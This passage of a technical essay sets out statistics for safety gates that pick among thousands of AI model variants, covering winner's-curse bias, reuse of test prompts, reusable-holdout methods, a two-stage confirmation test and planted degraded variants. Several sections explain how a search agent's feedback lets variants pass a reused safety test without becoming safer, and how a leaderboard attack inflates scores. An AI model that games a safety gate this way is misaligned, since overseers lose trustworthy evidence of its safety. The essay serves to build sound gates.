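Suppose all 5,000 variants are identical, with a true failure rate of 1%, and the developer tests each on 1,000 independent responses. Each variant has about a 1 in 2,100 chance of producing zero or one failure, but the chance that at least one of the 5,000 does so is about 91%. The lowest count averages 0.9 failures. Because of what statisticians call the winner's curse, the variant with that count appears to fail about a tenth as often as the incumbent, although the two are equally safe.

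An ordinary confidence limit is misleading here. One failure in 1,000 responses gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.47%, less than half the true rate. A Bonferroni correction for 5,000 variants raises the limit to about 1.4%, which is above the true rate.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a general formula for the bias. Suppose the variants' true failure rates follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and each measured rate has an independent error with standard deviation *e*. On average, the lowest of *K* measured rates is too low by

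κ_K × e²/√(s² + e²),

where κ_K is the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.03 for four variants, 1.77 for 16 and 3.68 for 5,000.

The winner's measured rate is better than the average by κ_K × √(s² + e²), and a fraction e²/(s² + e²) of that lead is luck. If the variants are identical, the whole lead is luck and the bias is κ_K × e. If true differences and measurement errors are equally large, half the lead is real and the bias is 29% smaller than for identical variants. Errors that affect every variant equally, such as those from a mild set of prompts, don't help one variant beat another, so they don't count towards e.

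The formula is inaccurate for very low counts. For 5,000 identical variants with 1,000 responses each, it gives a bias of 1.16 percentage points, which would put the winner's measured rate below zero. The exact bias is 0.91 points. With 5,800 responses each, the formula gives 0.48 points and the exact bias is about 0.44, so the winner's measured rate would still be about 0.56% instead of 1%.

The variant with the lowest count can still be a good choice. In the running example, the chance that any of the 250 degraded variants produces zero or one failure is about 1 in 100,000, so the chosen variant is almost certainly acceptable. But the developer shouldn't treat its score as an estimate of its failure rate.

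A gate also selects for variants that were lucky on the test. Degraded variants that pass the original gate average about 13 failures in 1,000 responses, although their true failure rate would produce 20 on average.

### Choosing the most capable variant

Developers often set a minimum safety requirement and then choose by capability among the variants that pass. If variants with degraded safety tend to be more capable because they refuse less, choosing this way can raise their share of the finalists.

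Under the original gate, about 38 degraded and 4,520 acceptable variants pass. If 20% of the degraded ones and 1% of the acceptable ones reach the developer's capability cut-off, about eight degraded and 45 acceptable variants become finalists. Degraded variants then make up 15% of the 53 finalists, compared with under 1% of all passes. The 20% and 1% are illustrative assumptions that no experiment has measured.

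Only the ratio between the two percentages affects the result. If degraded variants were five times as likely as other variants to reach the cut-off, instead of 20 times, about 4% of the finalists would be degraded. If they were less likely than other variants to reach it, choosing by capability would make the finalists safer. A developer can't know which case applies without retesting some finalists.

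A stricter safety gate reduces the problem. Under the same assumptions, a threshold of 12 failures would leave about two degraded variants among 40 finalists, and a threshold of 10 would leave about one in every 55 finalists. The Bonferroni-corrected gate with 5,800 responses limits the chance that any degraded variant passes, and therefore the chance of choosing one, to 0.25%.

### When the proposer has seen earlier scores

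So far, the variants haven't depended on the test prompts. In an automated search, an agent typically uses each variant's score to design the next one. If the evaluator keeps using the same prompts, the agent can learn what lowers the failure count on those prompts in particular.

Suppose a degraded variant consistently fails on 20 of 1,000 test prompts, and an agent finds a change that makes it refuse ten of them. The measured failure rate falls from 2% to 1%, and the variant passes. Its true failure rate has barely changed, because those ten prompts are a tiny part of the test distribution. The nominal false-pass rate of 15% no longer applies, because it was calculated for variants chosen independently of the prompts.

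The agent doesn't need to see the prompts or intend to cheat. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an ordinary analysis of pure noise. The data had 10,000 training and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in both sets, combined the 500 strongest into a classifier, and scored it on the same held-out examples. No classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%, but the reported accuracy was over 63%.

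*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs only the total score. An attacker submits random answers to a set of yes/no questions, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. In a test, the combined answers did much better than chance on the 4,000 scored questions but no better than chance on 8,000 others.

With *k* submissions and *n* questions, this attack can inflate the score by an amount proportional to √(k/n). For a batch of submissions fixed in advance, the error of the best score grows only as √(ln k/n). Going from 100 to 5,000 submissions multiplies the attack's inflation by seven and the fixed batch's error by less than 1.4. Most searches aren't deliberate attacks, so they will usually overstate the score by less than the first formula suggests, but the corrections for a fixed batch don't limit that overstatement.

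The problem doesn't arise if the agents receive no safety feedback until the whole search is over. The developer can then test all 5,000 variants on one set of prompts and use the ordinary Bonferroni correction. This works for agents trying to improve capability, but agents trying to repair a safety failure, like those of Chen and colleagues, need some safety feedback during the search.

### Fresh prompts and a separate confirmation test

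The most direct remedy is to use each set of prompts only once. Every test is then valid at its nominal error rate, whatever the agent learned from earlier tests. But the number of prompts needed grows in proportion to the number of variants. Testing 5,000 variants on 5,800 new prompts each takes 29 million prompts, while common jailbreak datasets have 100 to 500. A developer might generate prompts automatically, but the new ones have to come from the same distribution as the old ones. To keep the benefit of paired comparisons, the developer also has to run the incumbent on every new set.

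Selecting a finalist first and then confirming it usually requires fewer test responses. The agents search on a development set, which they may reuse freely. The developer then picks a finalist and tests it once on prompts that weren't used in the search. Because the choice of finalist doesn't depend on those prompts, the test needs only the 1,550 responses calculated for a single variant, whether the search produced ten variants or 5,000.

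A confirmation test also deals with selection by capability. If its false-pass rate is 5%, it rejects about 95% of degraded finalists, even if the first gate let through an unusually large share of degraded variants. But if the developer tests a second finalist whenever the first fails, there are two chances of a false pass, so the developer has to decide in advance how many finalists to test and correct for that number.

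Confirmation prompts are no longer fresh once their results influence the search. If a developer tells the agents why a finalist failed and asks them to fix it, the next confirmation needs either new prompts or a correction for reuse. TRUST, by Gao and colleagues, includes such a correction, which relies on an assumed limit to the inflation from reuse.

### Returning only pass or fail

Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, propose reusing the hidden test set but telling the researcher only whether each hypothesis passed, not the score, the p-value or any other sign of how close the result was. The method suits searches that end after one or a few hypotheses pass.

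This works because an agent that has received only the answer "fail" would propose the same next variant if the evaluator had never run the tests and had replied "fail" every time. Up to the first pass, the sequence of variants therefore doesn't depend on the hidden prompts, and the developer can treat it as a list fixed in advance. If the search tests at most 5,000 variants and stops at the first pass, a false-pass rate of 0.001% per test keeps the total chance of a false pass at or below 5%. Each variant still has to answer 5,800 prompts, but the developer can use the same prompts for all of them.

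If the search continues after a pass, the agent learns something from when that pass occurred. Dwork and colleagues prove that, in this situation, a test's false-pass rate can rise by at most a factor equal to the number of possible histories of earlier results. Ten pass/fail results have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible histories if any sequence can occur, but far fewer if passes are rare.

The next table applies this bound to the running example, with up to 5,000 tests, a total budget of 5% and a false-fail rate of 5%. The second column adds up the possible histories before each test.

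| Search ends at | Histories, added over all tests | False-pass rate allowed per test | Responses per variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5,800 |
| Second pass | 12.5 million | 4 in a billion | 9,400 |
| Third pass | 21 billion | 2.4 in a trillion | 12,800 |
| Tenth pass | 2.7 × 10³⁰ | 1.9 × 10⁻³² | 33,000 |

These response counts use the normal approximation, which overestimates the number needed this far into the tail. Each extra pass adds roughly 3,000 responses per variant, which is practical for a few passes but not for thousands.

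That is a problem for safety gates, because most variants may be acceptable and pass. In the running example, about 4,500 of the 5,000 variants would pass. The developer can avoid this by returning a single combined result that few variants would achieve, such as "safe enough and clearly more capable than the incumbent". They could also run the hidden safety test only on the few variants that already meet the capability requirement.

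The evaluator must not reveal the score indirectly. With an early-stopping test, for example, the time until the result arrives shows roughly how many responses the test needed, which indicates how well the variant scored. Returning all results after the same delay would prevent this.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

An agent trying to improve a score will often need more than a pass or fail. Dwork and colleagues designed a reusable holdout, called Thresholdout, that returns numbers but limits how much they depend on the hidden data. Applied to safety prompts, it would work as follows:

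1. The agent measures the variant's failure rate on development prompts, which it can use freely.
2. The evaluator measures the rate on hidden prompts and compares the two.
3. If they differ by less than a set tolerance, with a little random noise added to the comparison, the evaluator returns the development rate. The agent learns only that the two rates roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, the evaluator returns the hidden rate with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

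The added noise prevents the agent from learning much about individual prompts. In the experiment where no attribute predicted the label, Thresholdout stopped the classifier from fitting the held-out examples. Selection with Thresholdout still found a good classifier when some attributes did predict the label.

The method isn't precise enough for rare failures unless the hidden set is very large. The experiment used a tolerance of four percentage points, which is four times the incumbent's failure rate in the running example. Even with a budget of one, the theorem would require about 200 million hidden prompts to keep the answers to 5,000 queries all within one percentage point of the truth with 95% probability. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings needed for the proof aren't meant for direct use, and their experiment worked with much less noise. But a developer who relaxes the settings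 like this loses the formal guarantee.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. It releases a new, rounded score only if a submission beats the best score so far by more than a chosen margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so an agent can't learn from small random changes. The margin also limits the number of releases, since a failure rate that starts at 1% can improve by 0.25 percentage points at most four times.

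With k submissions and n test questions, the Ladder's error in the best score is provably at most proportional to (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), so thousands of submissions add little to it. But this bound shrinks more slowly with the number of questions than the error in an ordinary test, which shrinks as 1/√n. When the leaderboard was recomputed for 1,785 submissions to a photo-quality competition on Kaggle, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the result shows that the Ladder did little harm to the ranking, but not that it prevented overfitting.

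The Ladder suits agents trying to lower the failure rate. It is less useful for a gate that only checks whether a variant is no worse than the incumbent, because it would return the old score for both an equally safe variant and a much less safe one.

Several agents can also get around the limit on feedback if each has its own Ladder and they share results. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed to keep the error fixed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. When agents read each other's results, as Chen and colleagues' agents did, the evaluator should keep one record of the best score for the whole group.

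### An experiment with reused test questions

Hu and Tang measured how much reusing test questions inflates scores when language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model received its current instruction and four mistakes, then wrote four new versions. The system scored these versions on a fixed set of questions. Under the greedy acceptance rule, it kept the best version if that version scored higher than the current instruction.

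After an exploratory study, they wrote down five hypotheses and the design before starting the main runs. The study covered two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and three tasks: classifying questions (TREC), classifying bank customers' messages (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each of the four combinations in the next table had nine test conditions with eight random seeds each. The mistakes shown to the model came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. They measured held-out accuracy on a further 600 questions per task, which the system never used for selection.

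They finished the analysis script ten minutes after the runs began, when 16 of 336 had finished, and later changed it only to fix an output error. The results for greedy acceptance, in percentage points, were:

| Model and task | True gain, 16 questions | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 questions | True gain, 256 questions | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
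| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four cases and narrowly missed significance on Banking77. Larger selection sets also led to better instructions on TREC, but not on GSM8K.

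The problem also appeared with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, when it started from a competent instruction. In the four planned runs per task with 16 questions, the reported gains averaged 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and didn't change on Banking77.

The stricter acceptance rules didn't improve the final result. One rule chose the best version on half of the selection questions and required it to beat the current instruction on the other half. With 16 questions, this rule ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance on average, a difference that could be due to chance. A rule that used pilot data to estimate how often changes help ended 2.1 points below, just short of statistical significance. A rule that required significance at the 5% level on McNemar's test ended 7.4 points below greedy acceptance on TREC with the smaller model and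 12.3 points below with the larger one.

These tests had little chance of succeeding with so few questions. The confirmation half had eight, and the system reused both halves in every round, so it did not run the single test on fresh prompts described above. McNemar's test accepted only three changes in 32 runs. Hu and Tang point out that choosing the best of four versions and reusing the questions each invalidate the test's nominal 5% error rate.

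Greedy acceptance may also have had some accidental protection, because once an instruction gets a lucky score, later versions have to beat that score on the same questions, which makes further changes harder to accept. The data fit this explanation, but the study didn't isolate the effect. A safety gate with a fixed limit wouldn't have this protection, because one variant's lucky score doesn't make the limit stricter for later variants.

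All these results concern task accuracy, so they don't show how much a reused safety test would overstate safety. They are still good reason not to report the score used to select a model as evidence of its safety. They also don't show that safety gates should accept changes greedily, because final accuracy can rise even if several accepted changes are harmful, as long as others help more. A safety gate is meant to keep harmful changes out.

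On that measure, the stricter rules did better. Across the 32 runs with 16 questions, greedy acceptance kept 69 changes, of which 19 lowered held-out accuracy. Select-then-confirm kept 31, of which five lowered it, and McNemar's test kept three, none of which lowered it. Some of these drops may be noise, since the held-out measurements have a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points. Counting only drops of at least 1.8 points gives 13, four and zero, respectively. The study's pre-registered tests didn't cover these counts, so they are only suggestive.

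Hu and Tang recommend checking the first and last instructions on questions not used for selection. With 64 such questions, the average bias in the reported gain disappeared, and the typical error fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points for runs with 16 selection questions. The check took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number used in the search. A safety check for rare failures needs far more prompts, because a variant that fails 2% of the time would produce only about one failure in 64 responses.

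## A complete gate for 5,000 variants, and how to check one

A developer with 5,000 variants can screen them all with a short test, pick out the few worth deploying, and give only those a long test on new prompts. In the running example, this takes about 5.2 million responses, compared with 29 million for testing every variant at the Bonferroni level.

### The procedure

The developer completes the first three steps before anyone sees a score.

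1. Define the failure. Write down which answers count as unsafe, where the test prompts come from, the unacceptable failure rate (2%) and the error budget for the final test (5%).
2. Fix the configuration, including the judge, its instructions, the temperature and the treatment of responses that the judge can't grade. Measure the noise on the incumbent and check the judge against human labels.
3. Set aside at least 3,600 confirmation prompts that no agent has seen, and fix the screening threshold and the capability cut-off.
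4. Screen all 5,000 variants on 1,000 responses each, and pass those with at most 15 failures. About 4,560 pass.
5. Apply the capability cut-off, which leaves 53 finalists under the earlier assumptions.
6. Close the list. Freeze the finalists' weights and divide the 5% by 53, which allows each test a false-pass rate of 0.094%. The earlier formula gives about 3,600 responses per finalist, and the exact binomial test gives a threshold of 46 failures.
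7. Run each finalist once on the 3,600 confirmation prompts, with one response per prompt, and pass those with at most 46 failures.
8. Choose any finalist that passed, and deploy exactly the weights that were tested.

The number of finalists depends only on the screen and the capability scores, so the developer doesn't have to know it in advance, but must settle it before the first confirmation result arrives.

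Wu and colleagues follow a similar protocol in their Statistical Gödel Machines. They keep the evaluator, the confirmation data and the error-budget records in a protected layer that the system under test can't change. In their image-classifier experiment, they removed duplicates and divided the images into separate sets for training (49,977), development (13,769), confirmation (49,968) and a final audit (12,804). They also compared file hashes to check that the accepted model was the one used in the next round of training.

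The judge's instructions in step 2 should specify how to score borderline cases, such as an answer that refuses a request but gives away part of the method. Otherwise the judge may score them by its own criteria. In tests outside safety, Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol 400 comparisons in which the instructions didn't determine a winner. In 29.8% of them, the model picked a winner without stating the assumption behind its choice.

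A gate also needs a rule for ungraded responses. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for systems that look up documents before answering, with four outcomes (promote, manual review, block and not evaluable). It can never promote a system when evidence is missing. If the judge returns a malformed score, the gate records an error and sends the case to a person. For a safety gate with thousands of responses, the simplest safe rule is to count every ungraded response as a failure. Dropping them could help a degraded variant pass, since a judge model may decline to grade the most dangerous answers.

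### What the two stages cost

| Test | Variants | Responses each | Responses in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5 million |
| Confirmation | 53 | 3,600 | 190,000 |
| Both stages | | | 5.2 million |
| Strict test of every variant | 5,000 | 5,800 | 29 million |

The two-stage design uses less than a fifth of the responses. The developer can give all the finalists the same 3,600 prompts, because it closes the list of finalists before using those prompts and because the Bonferroni correction holds under any correlation between tests.

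Of the 53 finalists, about 45 are acceptable and eight are degraded. About 43 of the acceptable ones pass the confirmation test. Each degraded finalist has a 0.063% chance of passing, which is below the permitted 0.094% because the threshold is a whole number. The chance that at least one of the eight passes is about 0.5%.

The screen accounts for 96% of the safety responses, and the developer may be able to avoid most of them by measuring capability first. Under the earlier assumptions, 20% of the 250 degraded variants and 1% of the 4,750 acceptable ones reach the capability cut-off, about 98 in all. Screening only those takes 98,000 responses and produces the same 53 finalists, which reduces the total for both stages from 5.2 million safety responses to about 290,000.

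This order makes sense if the developer measures every variant's capability anyway. Screening every variant for safety is necessary if the agents need a safety score to guide the search, or if capability tests cost more than safety tests.

### What the 5% covers

The developer can claim at most a 5% chance that one or more degraded finalists pass the confirmation test. This holds even if all 53 finalists are degraded, so it doesn't depend on the assumption that 5% of variants are degraded or on how well the screen works. It also holds whichever finalist the developer picks afterwards.

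The claim doesn't cover the other 4,500 or so variants that passed the screen, about 30 of which are degraded. To use one of those later, a developer has to run another confirmation test and reserve part of the error budget for it. The 5% applies to one search, so a developer who repeats the whole procedure every month has a new 5% chance of error each time.

The claim also covers only the failure that the developer defined, at a rate of 2% or more, on prompts like those in the test. A finalist that fails on 1.9% of responses isn't degraded by this definition. A finalist could pass and still be dangerous in another language or in long conversations that the test didn't include. And the claim applies only to the tested checkpoint, not to a model retrained with the same recipe.

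Some guarantees for gates are weaker than this one. In *The Price of Correlated Tests*, Pollanen (2026) calculates the probability that a model that passed a set of benchmarks is acceptable. His figure applies to a candidate drawn at random before testing, and he warns that it doesn't cover a winner the developer picks from the models that passed.

### Changing the assumptions

The table changes one assumption at a time. The second column shows the result if the developer keeps the original test length or doesn't know the assumption is wrong. The third shows what a corrected test needs.

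| Change | Without a correction | With a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable rate of 1.2% instead of 2% | 5% limit holds, but only about 1% of acceptable finalists pass | 67,000 responses per finalist |
| Effective sample half the nominal one | False-pass rate of 1.1% per finalist, so the 5% limit fails | 7,200 responses per finalist |
| Judge misses a third of failures | False-pass rate of about 43% per finalist, so the 5% limit fails | 5,400 responses per finalist, or more if the miss rate is uncertain |

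Lowering the unacceptable rate only increases the number of responses needed. If the developer sets it at 1.2%, a degraded variant is hard to tell from an acceptable one at 1%. The original screen passes about 85% of the degraded variants and 95% of the acceptable ones. About 87 finalists then need 67,000 responses each, or 5.8 million in all, which brings the total with the screen to about 10.8 million. Testing all 5,000 variants at the strict level would take nearly 500 million, so the two-stage design saves even more here.

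If the developer can't collect 67,000 responses, the 5% limit still holds as long as they recalculate the threshold for the new rate. With 3,600 responses, the threshold falls to 23 failures, and the gate rejects nearly every acceptable finalist. If they keep the old threshold of 46, a variant that fails on 1.2% of responses passes about 70% of the time, because that threshold was set for a 2% failure rate.

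The guarantee fails if the developer ignores correlation between responses. Suppose the 3,600 responses come from 1,200 prompts with three responses each, and the within-prompt correlation is 0.5. The design effect is then 2, so the effective sample size is 1,800. A degraded finalist still averages 72 failures, but the count varies more, so it falls to 46 or below about 1.1% of the time instead of 0.063%. With eight degraded finalists, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 9%.

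The same mistake does less damage in the screen. If the 1,000 screening responses have an effective sample size of 500, about 25% of degraded variants pass instead of 15%, and about 12 become finalists instead of 8. A confirmation test with independent responses would keep its 5% limit. A developer with a limited supply of good prompts should therefore save them for the confirmation test.

A judge that misses a third of the failures does the most harm. It lowers a degraded variant's observed failure rate to 1.33%, so about 73% of the degraded variants pass the screen. The number of finalists rises to about 84, of which 37 are degraded. About 16 of those also pass the confirmation test because it uses the same judge, and they make up about a quarter of the variants that pass both stages.

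If the developer knows that the judge catches exactly two-thirds of failures and never flags a safe answer, they can lower the threshold to match, and 5,400 responses per finalist are enough. In practice, they have to estimate the judge's accuracy from human labels. If they have 100 human-labelled unsafe responses and apply the correction by Feng and colleagues for an imperfect judge, they need about 10,000 responses per finalist. With fewer than about 45 human-labelled unsafe responses, no number of judge-labelled responses would keep both error rates at their intended levels. At a failure rate of 1%, finding 100 unsafe responses means labelling about 10,000 responses by hand.

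Many developers use a suite of separate benchmarks instead of one long test, which requires another assumption about correlation. Pollanen gives an example in which 12 benchmarks screen 500 checkpoints, ten of them acceptable, and a checkpoint must pass all 12 to be released. Each benchmark passes a bad checkpoint 30% of the time and fails a good one 5% of the time. If the correlation between benchmarks is 0.2, the gate releases 0.4 bad checkpoints on average, and 94% of the released checkpoints are good. If the correlation is 0.4, it releases 4.3 bad checkpoints on average, and 62% of the released checkpoints are good.

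For a pool with 100 bad candidates for every good one, Pollanen calculates that a checkpoint must pass eight benchmarks for 99% of releases to be good if the benchmarks are independent, and 5,182 if their correlation is 0.5. In the second case, the gate would also reject more than 90% of the good candidates. These figures come from a model in which a single hidden factor links the benchmarks, not from measurements of real suites, but they show that a developer who doesn't measure the correlation could use far too few benchmarks. The developer has to measure it separately among good models and among bad ones, which requires some models that are known to be bad.

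### Planting degraded variants

The false-pass rate of 0.063% comes from a calculation. To check it, the developer can plant variants with a known failure rate among the real ones and count how many pass. The people and agents running the test shouldn't know which variants are planted.

A planted variant should fail on close to 2% of responses, because one that fails on 10% will almost never pass even a badly designed gate. The developer can get close to a chosen rate by combining two models. If the incumbent fails on 1% of responses and a model without refusals fails on 80%, sending a random 1.27% of prompts to the second model gives a combined failure rate of 2%.

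Such a mixture fails on random prompts, so it won't expose problems that arise when failures cluster on a few topics. To find those, the developer needs some variants with realistic faults, such as models fine-tuned on data that weakens their refusals in one area. Their true failure rates have to come from human labels, because if the developer relied on the judge, variants whose failures it misses would look acceptable and the developer would never plant them. Measuring a 2% failure rate to within 0.2 points takes about 19,000 labelled responses, so most developers could afford only a few such variants.

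The screen is the easiest stage to check because its false-pass rate is high. Of 300 planted variants, about 46 should pass, and the number should fall between 34 and 58 in 95% of checks if each variant has its own prompts. About 74 would pass if the effective sample size were half the nominal one, and about 220 would pass if the judge missed a third of the failures. This check takes 300,000 responses and can reveal faults that would also affect the confirmation test.

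The confirmation test is harder to check because almost no planted variant should pass. If none of 300 passes, the rule of three puts the false-pass rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. The permitted rate is about ten times lower, at 0.094%, so the result is inconclusive. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026), which measures false releases by a gate around a small language model, uses a third outcome, besides success and failure, for tests with too few releases to support either.

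| False-pass rate to confirm | Planted variants needed, none passing | Responses each | Responses in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 3,600 | 1.1 million |
| 0.094% | 3,200 | 3,600 | 11 million |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 5,800 | 1.7 billion |

The last row is the strict level for testing all 5,000 variants. Confirming it directly would take about 60 times as many responses as the tests themselves. No developer is likely to do this, so a claimed false-pass rate of one in 100,000 depends on the statistical model. Planted variants can show that the model's predictions hold where passes are common. This makes the calculation for rare passes more credible but doesn't prove it correct.

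Pollanen reaches a similar result for certifying a gate from labelled candidates. To show that 99% of releases are good when there are 100 bad candidates for every good one, a developer choosing among 20 possible gates would need to test about 221,000 bad candidates and have none pass. That assumes the gate keeps at least 30% of the good ones. He also warns that checkpoints from one training run don't count as independent observations. The same applies to planted variants, since 300 copies of one fault may all pass or fail together.

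### What developers disclose

Developers publish little about how their safety gates work. The most detailed public documents are system cards, which accompany a new model and report its test results. They give many scores, often with margins of error, but much less information about what score would have stopped a release.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "blocking alignment evaluations" that a model must go through before employees can use it widely as a coding agent. The description gives no pass threshold. The card also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The sample is large, but it may contain fewer independent observations if many tasks were similar.

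The card says that Astra's regression on hateful content in tests with images "is not statistically significant". To judge whether the regression is small, the reader also needs the confidence interval and the largest decline OpenAI would accept. OpenAI later corrected some of the card's health scores because of a misconfigured evaluation, which shows that a published score can be wrong for reasons its margin of error doesn't cover.

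Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a harmless response rate of 96.34% (± 0.16) on single harmful requests, compared with 97.46% (± 0.13) for Opus 4.8. The failure rate therefore rose by 1.12 points, from 2.54% to 3.66%. This increase is nearly four times the sum of the two ± values, so it is unlikely to be noise. Opus 5 would have failed under the one-point margin in the running example.

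Anthropic calls the new model's performance on these evaluations "broadly comparable" to the old one's. It attributes the lower score mainly to answers about illegal drugs and disordered eating that gave too much detail. Opus 5 also refused fewer harmless requests, and with the instructions used on claude.ai the gap shrank to 0.25 points. These may be good reasons to release the model, but without a margin fixed in advance, readers can't tell whether the result met Anthropic's standard or Anthropic weighed it against the benefits afterwards.

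If the margins are 95% intervals for independent responses, ± 0.16 points corresponds to about 53,000 responses, which is more than enough for the confirmation test in the example. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* from 2025 gives a harmless rate of 98.76% (± 0.29) for an English-only test, which would be about 5,600 responses on the same assumptions.

Tests of longer conversations appear to be much smaller. On suicide and self-harm, Opus 5 responded appropriately in 69% of conversations (± 9), compared with 61% (± 10) for Opus 4.8. A nine-point margin corresponds to only about 100 conversations. Ruling out a ten-point decline, with both error rates at 5%, would take almost 500 conversations per model.

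Anthropic also says that it generally tests "multiple model snapshots" during training for the most serious risks, but doesn't say how many. Without the number of candidates, a reader can't correct for selection. Research papers sometimes report such a number. Chen and colleagues counted 1,601 methods, for example, but those were not candidates for release.

Zeloni and colleagues publish the decision rule of a gate that an IT consultancy uses with its clients. By default, the statistical part of the gate blocks a new version if there is at least an 80% probability that its pass rate is more than three points below the old version's. It sends the version to a person if the probability is between 50% and 80%, and promotes it otherwise. Like the rule that passes a variant unless it is significantly worse, this one makes false passes likely in small tests. In simulations, the gate promoted 22%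 to 35% of versions that had become worse, compared with 29% to 42% for a simpler gate.

The gate checks answers based on retrieved documents, not safety. In the paper's tests, GPT-4.1-nano, a cheap judge, followed the required format perfectly but scored only 0.60 at recognising answers that their sources didn't support, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o scored 0.78 overall, but between 0.62 and 0.88 depending on the subject. Zeloni and colleagues therefore require at least 100 human-labelled cases for each new subject before a judge's scores can block a release, and a new check whenever the judge model changes.

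### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who wasn't involved in the search can find most faults by reading the test plan and the log and running a few extra tests.

| Question | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|
| Did the developer fix the unacceptable rate before seeing any scores? | The limit has a later date than the first score, or lies just above the chosen variant's score. |
| Does a variant pass unless it is significantly worse? | Shorter tests pass more degraded variants, and the report gives "no significant regression" as the reason for a pass. |
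| How many independent prompts did the test use? | The incumbent's score varies more between fresh sets of prompts than the binomial formula predicts. |
| Did people check the judge on the finalists' own answers? | People find unsafe answers among those that the judge marked safe, and more of them for some variants than for others. |
| What happened to responses that the judge couldn't grade? | The number of graded responses is smaller than the number of prompts, and differs between variants. |
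| Does the log include every variant and every attempt? | Test numbers are missing, or the same weights appear under two names. |
| Were the confirmation prompts new to the search? | A finalist that passed does clearly worse on another fresh set of prompts. |
| Did the developer close the list of finalists before testing them? | The list contains a variant that the developer added after another one failed. |
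| In a chain of changes, did the developer compare each variant with a frozen reference? | Every step is within the margin, but the latest model is outside it when tested against the reference. |
| Are the deployed weights the ones that passed? | The file hashes differ, or the developer retrained or compressed the model after the test. |
| Is the stated false-pass rate measured or calculated? | The developer claims a rate far below 1% but planted only a few hundred degraded variants. |
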